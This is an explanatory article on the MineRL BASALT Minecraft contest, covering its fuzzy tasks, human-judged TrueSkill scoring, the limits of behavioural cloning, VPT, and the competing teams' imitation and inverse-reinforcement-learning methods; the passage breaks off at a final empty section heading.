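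In FindCave, the agent must end the attempt once it is inside a natural cave, and it may not dig down from the surface to reach one. The animal pen must have a gate and hold at least two animals, all of the same kind. The new house must be in a suitable place, such as beside the village path, and the agent finishes by turning round slowly to show the walls and roof.

The waterfall task changed slightly between 2021 and 2022. *MakeWaterfall*, the task's page on the contest's host platform, AIcrowd, lists two water buckets for 2021, enough for an endless supply of water in Minecraft. In 2022 the agent had one bucket and took its picture by pressing Escape instead of throwing a snowball.

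A program with access to the game's internal state could check much of the animal pen, such as the gate and the number of animals. From the first year, AIcrowd's *BuildVillageHouse* included two clauses that are much harder to formalise. One is that the house must be "in the style of the village". *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023) reproduces the organisers' clarification that agents need not copy an existing house and that slight deviations are more interesting. A program that compared the new house with its neighbours block by block would reward exact copies, while one that checked only the materials might accept a heap of the right blocks.

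The other clause is "without harming the village". The organisers gave examples of harm, including attacks on villagers, damage to houses or farms, and taking animals from existing pens, but no complete list. They also let agents reshape the ground to make room for building. A scoring program would therefore have to classify a flattened bank at the edge of a farm as damage or preparation, which most people could do by looking at it.

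### Any method, within a budget

Shah and colleagues called their approach "no-holds-barred", since nobody who builds an AI system for the real world has to use a particular method. Their main restriction was a ban on reading the game's internal state, because the real world has no simulator to query. The ban also covered training. For example, a team could not look up whether the agent was in a village and reward it for being there, even if the finished agent saw only pixels. AIcrowd's *NeurIPS 2022*, the second year's rulebook, explicitly allowed hand-written rules for moving around and programs that detect objects in the image.

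Teams had to submit their training code along with their agents. The organisers then reran the code of the likely prize-winners. Across all four tasks, each rerun could use up to four days of computing on a machine with one Nvidia K80 graphics card and up to ten hours of online feedback, which people give on the agent's own attempts during training. Contractors with under 30 minutes of instruction were to provide this feedback over a remote connection. AIcrowd warned teams in 2021 that network delay might make it hard for these contractors to play Minecraft well, which was a reason not to use the ten hours for new demonstrations.

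The organisers compared the retrained agents with the submitted ones only to catch teams that had exceeded the budget or taken data from the simulator and then handed in different training code. The retrained agents did not compete for the prizes. In 2021 every team the organisers checked passed. The check was simpler than planned because none of the top teams had used online feedback.

The ten hours did not include data that teams collected in advance. The organisers limited this data by deleting every file over 30 MB from a submission before retraining, which was also meant to keep out ready-made models. In 2022 they kept the limit but exempted two large resources they supplied. One was VPT, OpenAI's Minecraft model trained on about 70,000 hours of online video. The other was a set of nearly 14,000 demonstration videos, compared with 40 to 80 demonstrations per task the year before. Teams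 could add other public models if these fitted within the limit and had not been trained on Minecraft.

AIcrowd's *Welcome to NeurIPS 2022* also announced controls closer to those of a human player. To craft an item, an agent now had to open its inventory and move things with the mouse, instead of issuing a single command as before. VPT had already learned to do this. According to Milani and colleagues, all the 2022 agents could find their way around, and they differed mainly in whether they could place blocks and act coherently.

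The contest grew from 37 teams, 358 people and 271 submissions in 2021 to 63 teams, 446 people and 504 submissions in 2022, but the final table listed only ten teams in the first year and eleven in the second. Seven of the ten and eight of the eleven beat the average score of the organisers' baseline, an agent trained by behavioural cloning, which means learning to predict the action a human demonstrator took in each situation. Milani and colleagues suspect that most of the newcomers had little experience.

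MineRL Diamond, a sister contest with a reward function, drew about 1,190 submissions in 2021, more than four times as many as BASALT. Shah and colleagues attribute BASALT's lower number partly to a clumsy submission system and partly to the lack of a score, which left teams unsure whether a change to their agent had helped. For early tests, the organisers had suggested practising on a Minecraft task with a known reward, such as chopping trees, and letting a program imitate the judge. In 2022 they added an introductory track, in which agents earned a reward for each step towards making a diamond shovel.

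### From two videos to a ranking

The organisers ran each agent in a set of test worlds and recorded the attempts. A judge read the task description and watched videos of two agents. In 2022 both videos always started from the same point in the same world, so neither agent had easier terrain.

The judge first answered specific questions. For the waterfall task, according to the Milani and colleagues dataset, the judge recorded whether each player had made a waterfall and ended the video looking at it, then which player moved more efficiently, chose the better location, took the better picture and seemed more human. Finally, the judge chose the better player overall, or called a draw, and gave a reason of at least 100 characters. Only this overall verdict counted towards the ranking.

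A rating system called TrueSkill, which Microsoft researchers published in 2006, turned the verdicts into scores for each task. It represents what it has learned about an agent's skill as a bell curve. The mean $m$ is the agent's rating, and the standard deviation $s$ shows how uncertain the rating is. In any match, TrueSkill assumes that each agent performs at its own level plus or minus some luck, and that the better performance wins unless the two are within a margin $\varepsilon$ of each other, which makes a draw. If $b$ is the standard deviation of the luck, the first agent wins with probability

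$$P(1 \text{ beats } 2) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{m_1 - m_2 - \varepsilon}{\sqrt{2b^2 + s_1^2 + s_2^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $z$.

A win raises the winner's rating and lowers the loser's. The change is larger when the result is unexpected or the agent's rating is still uncertain. A draw between unequal agents generally brings their ratings closer together. Elo, the older system from chess, does not track uncertainty, which was one reason the organisers preferred TrueSkill. They also used the uncertainty to pick the next match, showing judges the pair whose result would reduce it the most.

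The ratings may be widely spread on one task and tightly bunched on another. If the organisers had simply averaged them, the task with the widest spread would have dominated the result. They therefore converted each rating $x$ on a task to

$$\hat{x} = \frac{x - \mu}{\max(\sigma, 1)},$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of all the agents' ratings on that task, and then combined the four results.

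The house task of 2021 shows why the divisor must be at least 1. No team made much progress on it, and the standard deviation of the scores was only about 0.09. The top team, mina, scored 0.18, and KAIROS scored −0.06. This gap of 0.24 could easily be chance, because TrueSkill's uncertainty about a single rating was typically around 0.7. With a divisor of 1, the gap stays at 0.24, but dividing by 0.09 would have turned it into 2.6, the same as KAIROS's lead over the next team in the waterfall task, which was by far the largest lead on any task.

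The floor affected who won. It also applied to FindCave and the animal pen in 2021, because the published scores on both have a standard deviation below 1. Shah and colleagues had proposed dividing by the standard deviation without a floor. Recalculated that way, the published scores put Obsidian first with 1.28, NotYourRL second with 0.85, mina third with 0.65, and KAIROS, the actual winner, fourth with 0.48.

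That order is partly due to meaningless differences between houses. But Obsidian still comes first and KAIROS third if the floor is kept for the house scores. The floor protects the ranking from noise, but it also gives more weight to tasks on which the agents differ widely. In 2021 that favoured KAIROS, which got nearly all of its final score from its waterfalls.

### How steady were the verdicts?

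Judges called 80 per cent of the matches in 2021 a draw. Draws show that two agents are close but give little help in ranking them. In 2022 the rate fell to 28 per cent for the FindCave task, 31 per cent for the waterfall task, and 44 per cent for both the pen and house tasks. Agents may have improved, but Milani and colleagues point out that the judges also changed. The organisers replaced a small group of hired contractors with workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. The 2022 field also included two expert human players and an agent that acted at random, and matches against these are probably easier to decide.

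The Mechanical Turk workers needed a record of more than 10,000 accepted tasks and had to pass a quiz on Minecraft. The organisers still removed 417 answers, about one in eight, after finding irrelevant or duplicated text in the reasons workers gave. That left 3,049 valid answers from 65 workers, none of whom supplied more than about a tenth. The judging cost nearly $15,000. The 17 agents in the dataset form 136 possible pairs on each task, so the 682 answers about waterfalls average only about five per pair, including draws. TrueSkill can work with so few because it also compares agents through the opponents they have in common.

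In 2021, the top three teams averaged 0.67, 0.61 and 0.55. Shah and colleagues said that a second run of the judging might well rank them differently, and a rough calculation supports this. If each task rating has an uncertainty of 0.7 and the errors are independent, a team's average over four tasks has an uncertainty of up to 0.35, and the difference between two teams' averages has an uncertainty of up to 0.5. The gaps among the top three are far smaller. Shah and colleagues considered the gap between these three and the rest large, but fourth-placed mina averaged 0.05, which is 0.50, or only about one standard deviation, behind third-placed NotYourRL.

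Teams had even less information about their performance during the contest. In 2021, a lottery encouraged visitors and rival teams to supply comparisons for the public leaderboard, but there were too few for a reliable ranking, and the final order was completely different. Shah and colleagues recommended that future organisers either make such a leaderboard accurate or drop it. In 2022, the organisers watched one recording of each agent per task and graded it from 1 to 5, where 1 meant a random agent and 5 meant human level. They used these grades only as a rough guide during the contest.

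In their proposal, Shah and colleagues anticipated the objection that human judgements cannot be repeated exactly. They replied that another panel judging the same matches should still reach similar results, even if the numbers differ. That is a reasonable defence of the broad grouping of agents but not of the order of the prizes, because the leading teams were so close in 2021.

Judges may also overlook something important or give weight to something trivial. Shah and colleagues did not consider this a major problem for a contest, because the teams' job was to satisfy the judges, whatever the organisers cared about. They accepted that in a real application somebody would have to check that the judgements reflect real value. By their reasoning the contest was fair to the teams, but it remains unclear how well a high rank measures what people want. A judge might, for example, prefer the agent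 that moves smoothly and not notice that its house stands on a farm. The specific questions help with this, since the form for the house task asked directly about harm to the village.

A TrueSkill score is also meaningful only within the group of agents that produced it. KAIROS won in 2021 with an average of 0.67 and GoUp won in 2022 with 0.73, but we can't tell from these scores which was better. The organisers responded in 2022 by including the two human players as a reference. They also set a standard that didn't depend on how good the other teams were, offering $100,000 for an agent that reached human level on at least three of the four tasks. Reaching human level on a task meant that judges preferred the agent's attempts to human demonstrations at least half the time.

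Milani and colleagues later released the videos and judgments for all 17 agents, so researchers can rate a new agent against those agents without repeating the old matches. They still need to pay people to judge the new matches. The dataset also lists the test worlds, so anyone comparing later results has to trust that nobody trained an agent on them.

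## How far does copying demonstrations go?

BASALT's organisers gave every team recordings of people doing the four tasks and a baseline agent that had learned to copy them. The copying method, behavioural cloning, needs no reward, no judges and no practice in the game. It only trains the agent to predict which keys a player pressed and how they moved the mouse, given what they saw.

If a player saw $o_t$ and took action $a_t$ at each of $T$ steps, training searches for the policy $\pi$ that minimises

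$$L(\pi) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi(a_t \mid o_1, \dots, o_t),$$

added up over all the demonstrations. A frame adds 0.11 to this loss if the policy gave the player's action a probability of 0.9, and 4.6 if it gave it 0.01. Nothing in the formula refers to waterfalls. A frame in which the player steps round a bush counts for as much as the one in which they empty the bucket.

A lower loss therefore doesn't guarantee a better agent. In *Playing Minecraft with Behavioural Cloning*, Kanervisto, Karttunen and Hautamäki (2020) describe an agent, trained only by cloning, that came fifth among 40 participants in a 2019 Minecraft contest. In their later experiments, the average score could jump from 9.5 to 13.1 depending on when they stopped training. *Video PreTraining (VPT)* also reports that the loss didn't reliably predict how well agents played, which slowed progress.

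### Drifting away from the demonstrators

During training, the agent sees only frames from people's games. Once it plays on its own, what it sees depends on its own actions. If it slips off a ledge into a river, it may face a view that no demonstrator recorded, and its next action is then little more than a guess.

Suppose the policy picks a wrong action with probability $\epsilon$ at each step while it remains in situations the demonstrators encountered. In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) explain that it can make as many as $T^2\epsilon$ mistakes over $T$ steps, because one early mistake may spoil every later step. The average waterfall demonstration from 2022 lasted 84 seconds, or 1,680 steps. If $\epsilon$ is one in a thousand, an agent that always recovered immediately would average about 1.7 mistakes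 per attempt. An agent that never recovered would make at least one mistake in 81 per cent of attempts and average about 870 mistakes per attempt.

Ross and colleagues' remedy is DAgger (Dataset Aggregation). The agent plays, an expert says what they would have done in each situation it reached, and the next policy trains on the old and new data together. If the expert can recover from any mistake within a few steps, the number of mistakes grows in proportion to $T$ instead of $T^2$. The researchers tested DAgger on a kart-racing game with a human expert and on Super Mario Bros. with a planning program as the expert. In BASALT, DAgger would have counted as online feedback, and the contractors would have had to supply key presses and mouse movements for a game the agent was controlling.

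Later theory suggests that the quadratic growth can sometimes be avoided. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) proves that the number of demonstrations needed doesn't have to grow with the length of the task, provided that the total reward for an attempt is limited and the policy class contains the demonstrator's own policy without being too large. The proof uses the fact that the sum of logarithms in the loss is the logarithm of a product, so a policy with a low loss gives a high probability to whole demonstrations as well as to single actions. In the paper's experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, longer tasks were no harder to clone.

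The waterfall task arguably meets the first condition, since a judge gives one verdict on the whole attempt. Whether it meets the second is doubtful, because Minecraft players act on plans and on memories of terrain they can't currently see, and two players looking at the same hillside may have different plans. Foster and colleagues accept that cloning is probably unstable in practice, and say that existing theory is often too coarse to explain why. Their demonstrators were programs trained by reinforcement learning, which are more uniform than a group of people.

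### One bucket in 1,680 frames

Shah and colleagues report that the 2021 baseline agent learned to walk up to waterfalls, presumably to photograph them, but seldom made one. They suspected this was because placing water was a tiny fraction of the demonstrators' actions.

If a player empties the bucket once in 1,680 frames, pouring makes up 0.06 per cent of the demonstration. A policy that has learned how common pouring is, but not when to do it, would give pouring a probability of 1/1,680 in every frame. Its loss over the whole demonstration would be about 8.4 higher than that of one that predicts the exact moment, or 0.005 higher per frame. The average loss of Kanervisto and colleagues' agent was about 1.5 at the end of training and varied by about 0.03 during training. An improvement of 0.005 would therefore be hard to notice, even though it determines whether the agent makes a waterfall.

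If this policy always takes the most probable action, it never pours. If it picks actions at random according to their probabilities, it pours once every 84 seconds on average, wherever it happens to be standing. (Real recordings are messier. With the controls of 2022, the right mouse button places cobblestone as well as water, and players clicked it between 20 and 40 times per waterfall.)

Ending the attempt is just as rare, and it cannot be undone. An agent that ends the attempt with a probability of 1/1,680 per frame has a 45 per cent chance of doing so within the first 50 seconds. The team Obsidian came second in 2021 by inferring a reward from the demonstrations. According to Shah and colleagues, its agent tended to stop too early, so the team let it end an attempt only when the probability of doing so passed a threshold.

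Rarity is only part of the explanation. Kanervisto and colleagues found that their agents gave some very rare actions a high probability at the right time. Crafting a wooden pickaxe made up 0.01 per cent of the data, yet the agents consistently gave it a probability above 50 per cent when they had the materials. They gave placing a crafting table a much lower probability, and often carried one around without putting it down. A possible reason is that these agents received their inventory as a list of numbers, which shows directly when there is enough wood to craft something but not whether a ledge is right for a waterfall.

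Kanervisto and colleagues also tried giving rare actions more weight in the loss and discarding frames that contained only common actions, but neither helped. When they hand-wrote rules for the crafting steps, three agents' scores rose by 30, 37 and 92 per cent.

### The demonstrations

If each player poured once, the 2021 demonstrations contained at most 80 examples of pouring for an agent to copy. The 2022 set was far larger, with 13,928 videos and 26 million image-action pairs by Milani and colleagues' count. Those videos cover 13,128 separate attempts, because the recording software split recordings every five minutes and one attempt at building a house can span three videos.

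| Task | Attempts | Hours | Ended by the player |
|---|---|---|---|
| FindCave | 5,466 | 91 | 93% |
| MakeWaterfall | 4,176 | 97 | 98% |
| CreateVillageAnimalPen | 2,708 | 89 | 95% |
| BuildVillageHouse | 778 | 85 | 92% |
| All four | 13,128 | 361 | 95% |

Milani and colleagues put the demonstrations at "over 600h" in their retrospective on the 2022 contest. The dataset that researchers can download contains 361 hours, which matches its 26 million frames at 20 frames a second.

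The last column of the table is the dataset's measure of success, which records whether the player ended the attempt instead of dying or running out of time. It doesn't measure the quality of the result. Twenty contractors, paid $20 an hour, recorded most of the data, with some help from the organisers. In 67 attempts at the cave task, the player found a cave and went on exploring instead of stopping. A few players finished their waterfall and then stared at it for three minutes until time ran out. Such cases make up less than 1 per cent of the data, but cloning imitates them like any other demonstration.

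### Learning from 70,000 hours of video

Far more Minecraft play is available in online videos than any contest could pay people to record, but the videos don't show which keys the players pressed. OpenAI got round this in two stages when training its VPT model. It first recorded contractors' key presses and mouse movements as they played, and used 1,962 hours of these recordings to train an action labeller (the paper calls it an inverse dynamics model). The labeller uses the frames both before and after each action. If water appears in front of the player in the next frame, for example, they have probably just emptied a bucket. On recordings not used in training, the labeller identified key presses with 90.6 per cent accuracy.

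OpenAI then ran the labeller on about 70,000 hours of online video, selected from some 270,000, and trained a policy to imitate the labelled play, using the loss given above. The policy's task is harder than the labeller's because the policy must predict a player's next action without seeing what happens afterwards. About $2,000 worth of contractor play, or 100 hours, would probably have been enough to train the labeller.

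The cloned policy could chop trees, swim, hunt animals and climb by stacking blocks under itself, but it made only 0.19 crafting tables an hour, compared with 5.44 for the contractors. *Spatial Reasoning and Planning for Deep Embodied Agents* (2024) points out that people in online videos pursue no particular task, so a policy cloned from the videos has no particular direction either. To address this, OpenAI continued the cloning on narrower data, a step known as fine-tuning. After fine-tuning on recordings of contractors building a simple house, the agent made 213 times as many crafting tables, or about 40 an hour, which is far more than a player needs. It also began to make stone tools.

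The organisers' new baseline for 2022 was VPT fine-tuned on the BASALT demonstrations. Starting from VPT meant that agents could now move around the world, but the baseline still averaged only −0.32, compared with −1.35 for a random agent and 2.17 and 2.43 for the two human players. Plain cloning was still not competitive, even with thousands of extra demonstrations and 70,000 hours of video. Part of the reason may have been that VPT's size makes it hard to fine-tune.

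The second- and third-place teams both kept the demonstrations and VPT but changed how their agents used them. GoUp, the winner, relied heavily on hand-written plans and is in the table for comparison.

| Score in 2022 | UniTeam | voggite | Cloned VPT baseline | GoUp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cave | 0.56 | 0.21 | −0.43 | 0.31 |
| Waterfall | −0.10 | 0.43 | −0.23 | 1.21 |
| Animal pen | 0.02 | −0.20 | −0.19 | 0.28 |
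| House | 0.04 | −0.18 | −0.42 | 1.11 |
| Average | 0.13 | 0.06 | −0.32 | 0.73 |

### voggite: extra weight and hand-coded triggers

The team voggite set out to improve the baseline. It first ran all the demonstrations through VPT and stored the embeddings, the lists of numbers the network uses to represent the state of the game. It then trained a small policy to predict the player's action from the stored embedding. Because the large network processed each demonstration only once, the team could test new ideas quickly.

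One of these ideas was to give rare actions more weight in the loss. Weighting makes the learner pay attention to pouring, but it also distorts the probabilities. If an action has probability $p$ in the data and its frames count $w$ times, a policy that cannot tell when the action is due will predict it with probability

$$\frac{wp}{wp + 1 - p}.$$

With $p$ at 1/1,680 and $w$ at 1,680, this comes to one half, so the agent would try to pour in about half of all frames. The method therefore works only if the embedding contains enough information to pick out the right moment, or if the weighting is much weaker.

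The team also treated certain actions as triggers. Using the bucket, for example, means that the building is over and the agent should climb down and find a view. The team listed such actions by hand and specified how each should change the probabilities of later actions. For instance, the agent became less likely to walk forwards once it had started to build.

voggite made the second-best waterfalls of any program in the contest, but it did no better than the baseline on the animal pen. The contest compared complete agents, so the scores can't show how much of the gain came from the weights and how much from the triggers. Kanervisto and colleagues' experience favours the triggers, since weighting had failed for them while hand-written steps had helped. The triggers also supplied something that a frame-by-frame loss does little to teach, namely that the task has stages and that one action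 marks the move from one to the next.

### UniTeam: looking up what a person did

UniTeam trained no new policy at all. Its agent looked for the moment in the demonstrations that most resembled its own situation and did what the player had done next. The steps were as follows:

1. Before the game, run the demonstrations through VPT and store an embedding for each moment, together with the player's action.
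2. During the game, compute the embedding of the current situation and find the stored one nearest to it, measuring distance by adding up the absolute differences between the two lists of numbers.
3. Copy the player's actions from that moment on, one per frame, and measure the distance again after each.
4. Search again after 128 steps (6.4 seconds), or sooner if the two situations have drifted too far apart.

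The method addresses both of cloning's weaknesses. An agent that has strayed can look for a demonstrator who was in a similar situation, although it will find nothing useful if nobody was. Rare actions also aren't averaged away, so if the copied stretch includes emptying a bucket, the agent empties its bucket too. However, the agent repeats the player's movements exactly until the next search, even where the terrain is a little different.

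UniTeam came first on the cave task, ahead of GoUp, but scored below voggite on waterfalls. Its members later tested the method outside the contest in *Behavioral Cloning via Search in Embedded Demonstration Dataset* (Malato, Hautamäki and colleagues, 2023), using only the first 100 of the 5,466 cave demonstrations. The search agent found a cave in 40 per cent of attempts, while VPT models of three sizes, fine-tuned on the same 100 demonstrations, did so in 15, 25 and 30 per cent. On four simpler tasks whose goals a program could check, only the search agent ever killed a spider or a zombie, and it was at most 5 percentage points behind at gathering wood and seeds.

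*Zero-Shot Imitation Policy via Search in Demonstration Dataset* (Malato, Leopold and colleagues, 2024) repeated the cave test and got 43 per cent for the search agent and between 24 and 33 per cent for the fine-tuned models. The largest model did worst this time, but its results varied too much between runs for the order of the three to mean much. Preparing the search took 32 minutes, and fine-tuning took two to three and a half hours. The exact settings seem to matter little, since searching every 32 steps with a stricter limit on drift gave the same 43 per cent.

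Both tests leave out half of BASALT's cave task: ending the attempt in the right place. The researchers disabled that action for all the agents, partly because they expected cloned agents to ignore something so rare in the data, and counted five seconds in a cave as a success. An image classifier, rather than a person, decided whether the agent was in a cave. The results therefore show that the search agent is better at getting into caves, but not whether it would recognize that it had reached one.

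The embeddings may also explain why the method did less well on the other tasks. When Malato and colleagues plotted them, frames from different demonstrations grouped mainly by how they looked. This helps with finding a cave, where what to do next depends mostly on the view, but less with building a house, where two similar views of a wall can come from different stages of the work.

### Where copying stopped, and what has moved since

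The contest scores only compare agents with each other, so UniTeam's near-zero scores on pens and houses mean that it was about average among its rivals, not that it completed the tasks. In *Self-Improving Video-to-Action Models*, Ryu, Chen and colleagues (2026) checked the contest recordings to see whether each task had been done. UniTeam's agent entered a cave in 7 of 11 worlds and the cloned baseline did so in 3 of 11. Neither completed any of the other three tasks, although judges preferred UniTeam's pens to the baseline's.

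This pattern fits the two weaknesses of cloning. Finding a cave mostly means continuing the same behaviour, and an agent that wanders off course can still come across one. Making a waterfall takes one decisive action and then different behaviour, and building pens and houses takes many such changes. Ryu and colleagues blame drift for the failures on multi-step tasks. Kanervisto and colleagues' experiments suggest that uncertainty about when to take a decisive action also matters, and the 2022 results can't separate the two causes.

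More recent work shows that this limit came from predicting key presses directly, and that agents can learn more from demonstrations. Ryu and colleagues' system, Mirror, learns from videos of human play to predict what a player would see next, and a second network works out which actions lead there. Mirror predicts again from wherever the agent has ended up, so earlier errors do not accumulate in the plan. When the second network was trained on contractors' recorded actions, Mirror made a waterfall and finished facing it in 5 of 11 worlds, using no reward or human judgement, but it still built no pens or houses.

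Mirror also did well on a much longer task. Trained only on recordings, it obtained a diamond in 5.5 per cent of hour-long games, compared with 0.7 per cent for the previous best agent trained without playing. OpenAI's model had needed reinforcement learning to get that far. But Mirror's video network could not keep track of an hour's work by itself, so Ryu and colleagues, like voggite, set the order of the stages by hand. Their program read the agent's inventory and chose the next item to get.

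## Is it better to infer the goal behind a demonstration than to copy the actions?

A player who carries a bucket of water up a hill, pours it over a ledge and steps back for a photograph could have taken another route and got an equally good picture. An agent that copies key presses can't distinguish the route from the purpose, and it has little guidance in situations the demonstrations don't cover. Inverse reinforcement learning infers from demonstrations the reward that the demonstrator seems to pursue. An agent could then practise in the game and use that reward in situations that no demonstrator recorded.

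### Many rewards fit the same behaviour

A reward of zero for every action is consistent with any demonstration, because it makes no behaviour better than any other. Current methods usually exclude this reward by assuming that people choose better actions exponentially more often, much as in Jeon and colleagues' rule.

That assumption still leaves many candidates. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, sets out a result that economists proved for models of consumer and business decisions. Take any function $\Phi$ of the state $s$, and let $\gamma$ be a discount factor slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The reward

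$$r'(s,a) = r(s,a) + \Phi(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\Phi(s')],$$

where $s'$ is the next state, leads to exactly the same behaviour as $r$. That makes potential-based shaping safe for a designer to add, but it also means that a learner can't detect it in what people do. More demonstrations don't help. If the learner knows $\gamma$ and how the environment works, this is the only ambiguity left, but it is a large one.

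### Matching behaviour with a discriminator

Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which Jonathan Ho and Stefano Ermon published in 2016, avoids having to choose one reward. It rewards the agent for moves that a discriminator classifies as a demonstrator's, as in the Hopper example. It keeps retraining the discriminator on the agent's latest play until the discriminator's accuracy is no better than chance.

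At that point it gives every move a probability of one half, so it contains no reward that could be used elsewhere. Kang therefore classes GAIL as imitation rather than reward recovery. GAIL still has an advantage over cloning, because the agent practises and gets a low reward when it strays from the demonstrations.

The training is delicate because the reward keeps changing while the agent learns from it. Stanford AI Lab's *Learning to Imitate* calls the combination "very brittle" and says it works poorly in complex games played from images. The KAIROS team tried GAIL in 2021 and gave it up, which Goecks and colleagues blame on the large observation space and the limited computing time.

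### One function in place of two

Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2021), in *IQ-Learn*, removed the contest between agent and discriminator by learning a single function, $Q(s,a)$. It estimates the total reward an agent can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and acts well afterwards, including a bonus for keeping its later actions varied (their entropy). The value of a state is

$$V(s) = \log \sum_a \exp Q(s,a),$$

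which is always slightly above the largest $Q$ in that state. With the bonus included, the best policy takes each action with probability

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \exp\big(Q(s,a) - V(s)\big).$$

By definition, $Q(s,a)$ is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of whatever comes next. Rearranging this gives the reward:

$$r_Q(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')].$$

So anyone who has $Q$ has both a policy and a reward. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning needs two nested loops. The outer loop looks for a reward under which the demonstrators do well compared with the best possible agent, and the inner loop has to train that agent again for every reward it considers. But the best agent's expected total, bonus included, is simply $V(s_0)$, the value of the starting state. The inner loop becomes unnecessary, and one objective remains:

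$$\max_Q\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{demos}}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \Big(r_Q(s_t,a_t) - \tfrac{1}{4\alpha}\, r_Q(s_t,a_t)^2\Big)\Big] - \mathbb{E}[V(s_0)].$$

The sum is the demonstrators' inferred reward minus a penalty that stops the rewards from growing without limit. The constant $\alpha$ sets how strict the penalty is. Garg and colleagues prove that the objective has a single peak as a function of $Q$, but training the weights of a neural network may still fail to reach it.

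### A waterfall in two states

Suppose the waterfall task had only two states. In the first, the player has a full bucket and can pour it or wander. In the second, the waterfall is in place, and the player can wander or photograph it, which ends the attempt. Here are two versions of $Q$ and the rewards they imply when $\gamma = 0.9$.

| State | Action | Probability | $Q$, version 1 | Reward | $Q$, version 2 | Reward |
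|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full bucket | Pour | 88% | 2 | 0.09 | 2 | −0.81 |
| Full bucket | Wander | 12% | 0 | −1.91 | 0 | −1.91 |
| Waterfall | Photograph | 88% | 2 | 2.00 | 3 | 3.00 |
| Waterfall | Wander | 12% | 0 | −1.91 | 1 | −1.81 |

In version 1, both states have the value $\log(e^2 + e^0) \approx 2.13$. The reward for pouring is therefore $2 - 0.9 \times 2.13 \approx 0.09$. Nothing follows the photograph, so its reward equals its $Q$. Version 2 adds 1 to the $Q$ of both actions in the waterfall state. That raises the state's value to 3.13 and lowers the reward for pouring to −0.81, but the probability of every action stays the same.

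In version 1 the player mildly enjoys pouring, while in version 2 they dislike it but do it to get the photograph. No recording of their play could show which version is true. If a player pours and then takes the photograph, the objective without its penalty is $0.09 + 0.9 \times 2 - 2.13 = -0.24$ for version 1 and $-0.81 + 0.9 \times 3 - 2.13 = -0.24$ for version 2. The penalty favours version 1, but only because its rewards are smaller.

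Economists deal with this by fixing the reward of one action in every state. If wandering is always worth 0, the same behaviour implies that pouring is worth 2 and the photograph about 21. Waiting a step reduces the photograph's value by only a tenth, so the photograph must be worth a lot for the player to hurry. The answer is now unique, but it depends on wandering being worth 0, and a player may well enjoy looking for a better view.

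The figure of −0.24 is also $\log 0.88 + 0.9 \log 0.88$, the sum of the log probabilities of the player's two actions, with the second discounted. Kang proves that, in general, IQ-Learn without the penalty fits the demonstrated actions just as behavioural cloning does. The supposed difference between inferring a goal and copying actions then comes only from the penalty and the practical details of training.

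Those details can still matter. The penalty contains the value of the next state, so training accounts for where an action leads, which cloning ignores. Garg and colleagues also found that estimating $V(s_0)$ from starting states alone led to overfitting. In the online version of IQ-Learn, they estimated it from whole attempts, half by the demonstrators and half by the agent. In exact arithmetic, the later values cancel and the result is the same. In practice, each update gives the demonstrators' behaviour a high reward and the agent's a low one, so the agent learns something about states that no demonstrator reached.

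### What team Obsidian built

Divyansh Garg, IQ-Learn's lead author, entered the 2021 contest with Edmund Mills as team Obsidian. They used the online version of IQ-Learn, so their agents learned from the organisers' demonstrations and from playing the game themselves, with no labels or judgements from people. The policy included an LSTM, a recurrent network that carries information forward from earlier frames.

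According to Shah and colleagues, the team deleted every step where a demonstrator did nothing and randomly shifted the images sideways to vary the data. It also set the confidence threshold for ending an attempt. Between tasks it changed only the list of available actions, how the inventory was encoded, the training length and a few settings such as network size.

*Training Smarter Bots for the Real World* (2022), an article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, says that the pair had three weeks and added no domain knowledge. The claim about domain knowledge is a little too strong, because choosing the actions and adding the threshold took some knowledge of the tasks. But KAIROS used far more. According to the article, it spent about five months coding expertise for each task, on top of labelling its images.

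| Score in 2021 | Obsidian | KAIROS | Cloned baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cave | 1.07 | −0.23 | −0.26 |
| Waterfall | 0.21 | 2.81 | −0.43 |
| Animal pen | 1.00 | 0.15 | −0.04 |
| House | 0.15 | −0.06 | −0.12 |
| Average | 0.61 | 0.67 | −0.21 |

Obsidian was the only team to place in the top two on every task, coming first on the cave task and second on the others. KAIROS finished ahead overall because of its results on the waterfall task. Obsidian's result is strong for a method that its makers barely adjusted between tasks, and it is the best evidence from 2021 that a general learner could compete with months of specialised work.

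The scores are relative, though, and the agents' behaviour was less impressive than they suggest. Garg reports in the Stanford AI Lab article that the agent was good at finding caves and making waterfalls but often failed to close its pens around the animals. It left houses messy and unfinished, often abandoning one to start another. Stanford HAI adds that the agent once stacked fences into a skyscraper and once penned in a villager instead of an animal.

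The house score of 0.15 is no evidence of skill, because the gaps between teams on that task were well within the noise.

### The method or the memory?

Obsidian beat the cloned baseline by an average of 0.82 across the four tasks, a gap large enough that the improvement is probably real. It is much less clear that IQ-Learn caused the improvement.

Shah and colleagues report that the LSTM let the agent learn behaviour that similar policies without memory did not, such as swimming, which requires repeating one action for many frames. In the waterfall task, the agent learned to stay close to the waterfall after pouring it and end the attempt, when it would otherwise have moved away. They say this was a significant part of the difference between success and failure on the task, which also benefited most from training on longer sequences. An agent without memory could tell from its inventory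 that it had emptied a bucket, but after turning round it would have no record of where the waterfall was.

These observations concern IQ-Learn with and without memory, and include no scores. Nobody published results for plain cloning with the same LSTM, the same idle steps deleted and the same threshold. NotYourRL, which placed third, is a rough substitute because its submitted agent also learned only by imitation, though with a different method. Its average score was too close to Obsidian's to show which was better, and it built the best-rated pens in the contest.

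Kang cites a 2022 study of ValueDICE, a related method that also takes the environment's behaviour into account. The study found that its gains over a strong cloning baseline came entirely from differences in network design and regularisation. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, likewise advises researchers to check data coverage, the length of history the policy sees and the training choices when imitation fails, before they blame cloning itself.

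### Later comparisons with cloning

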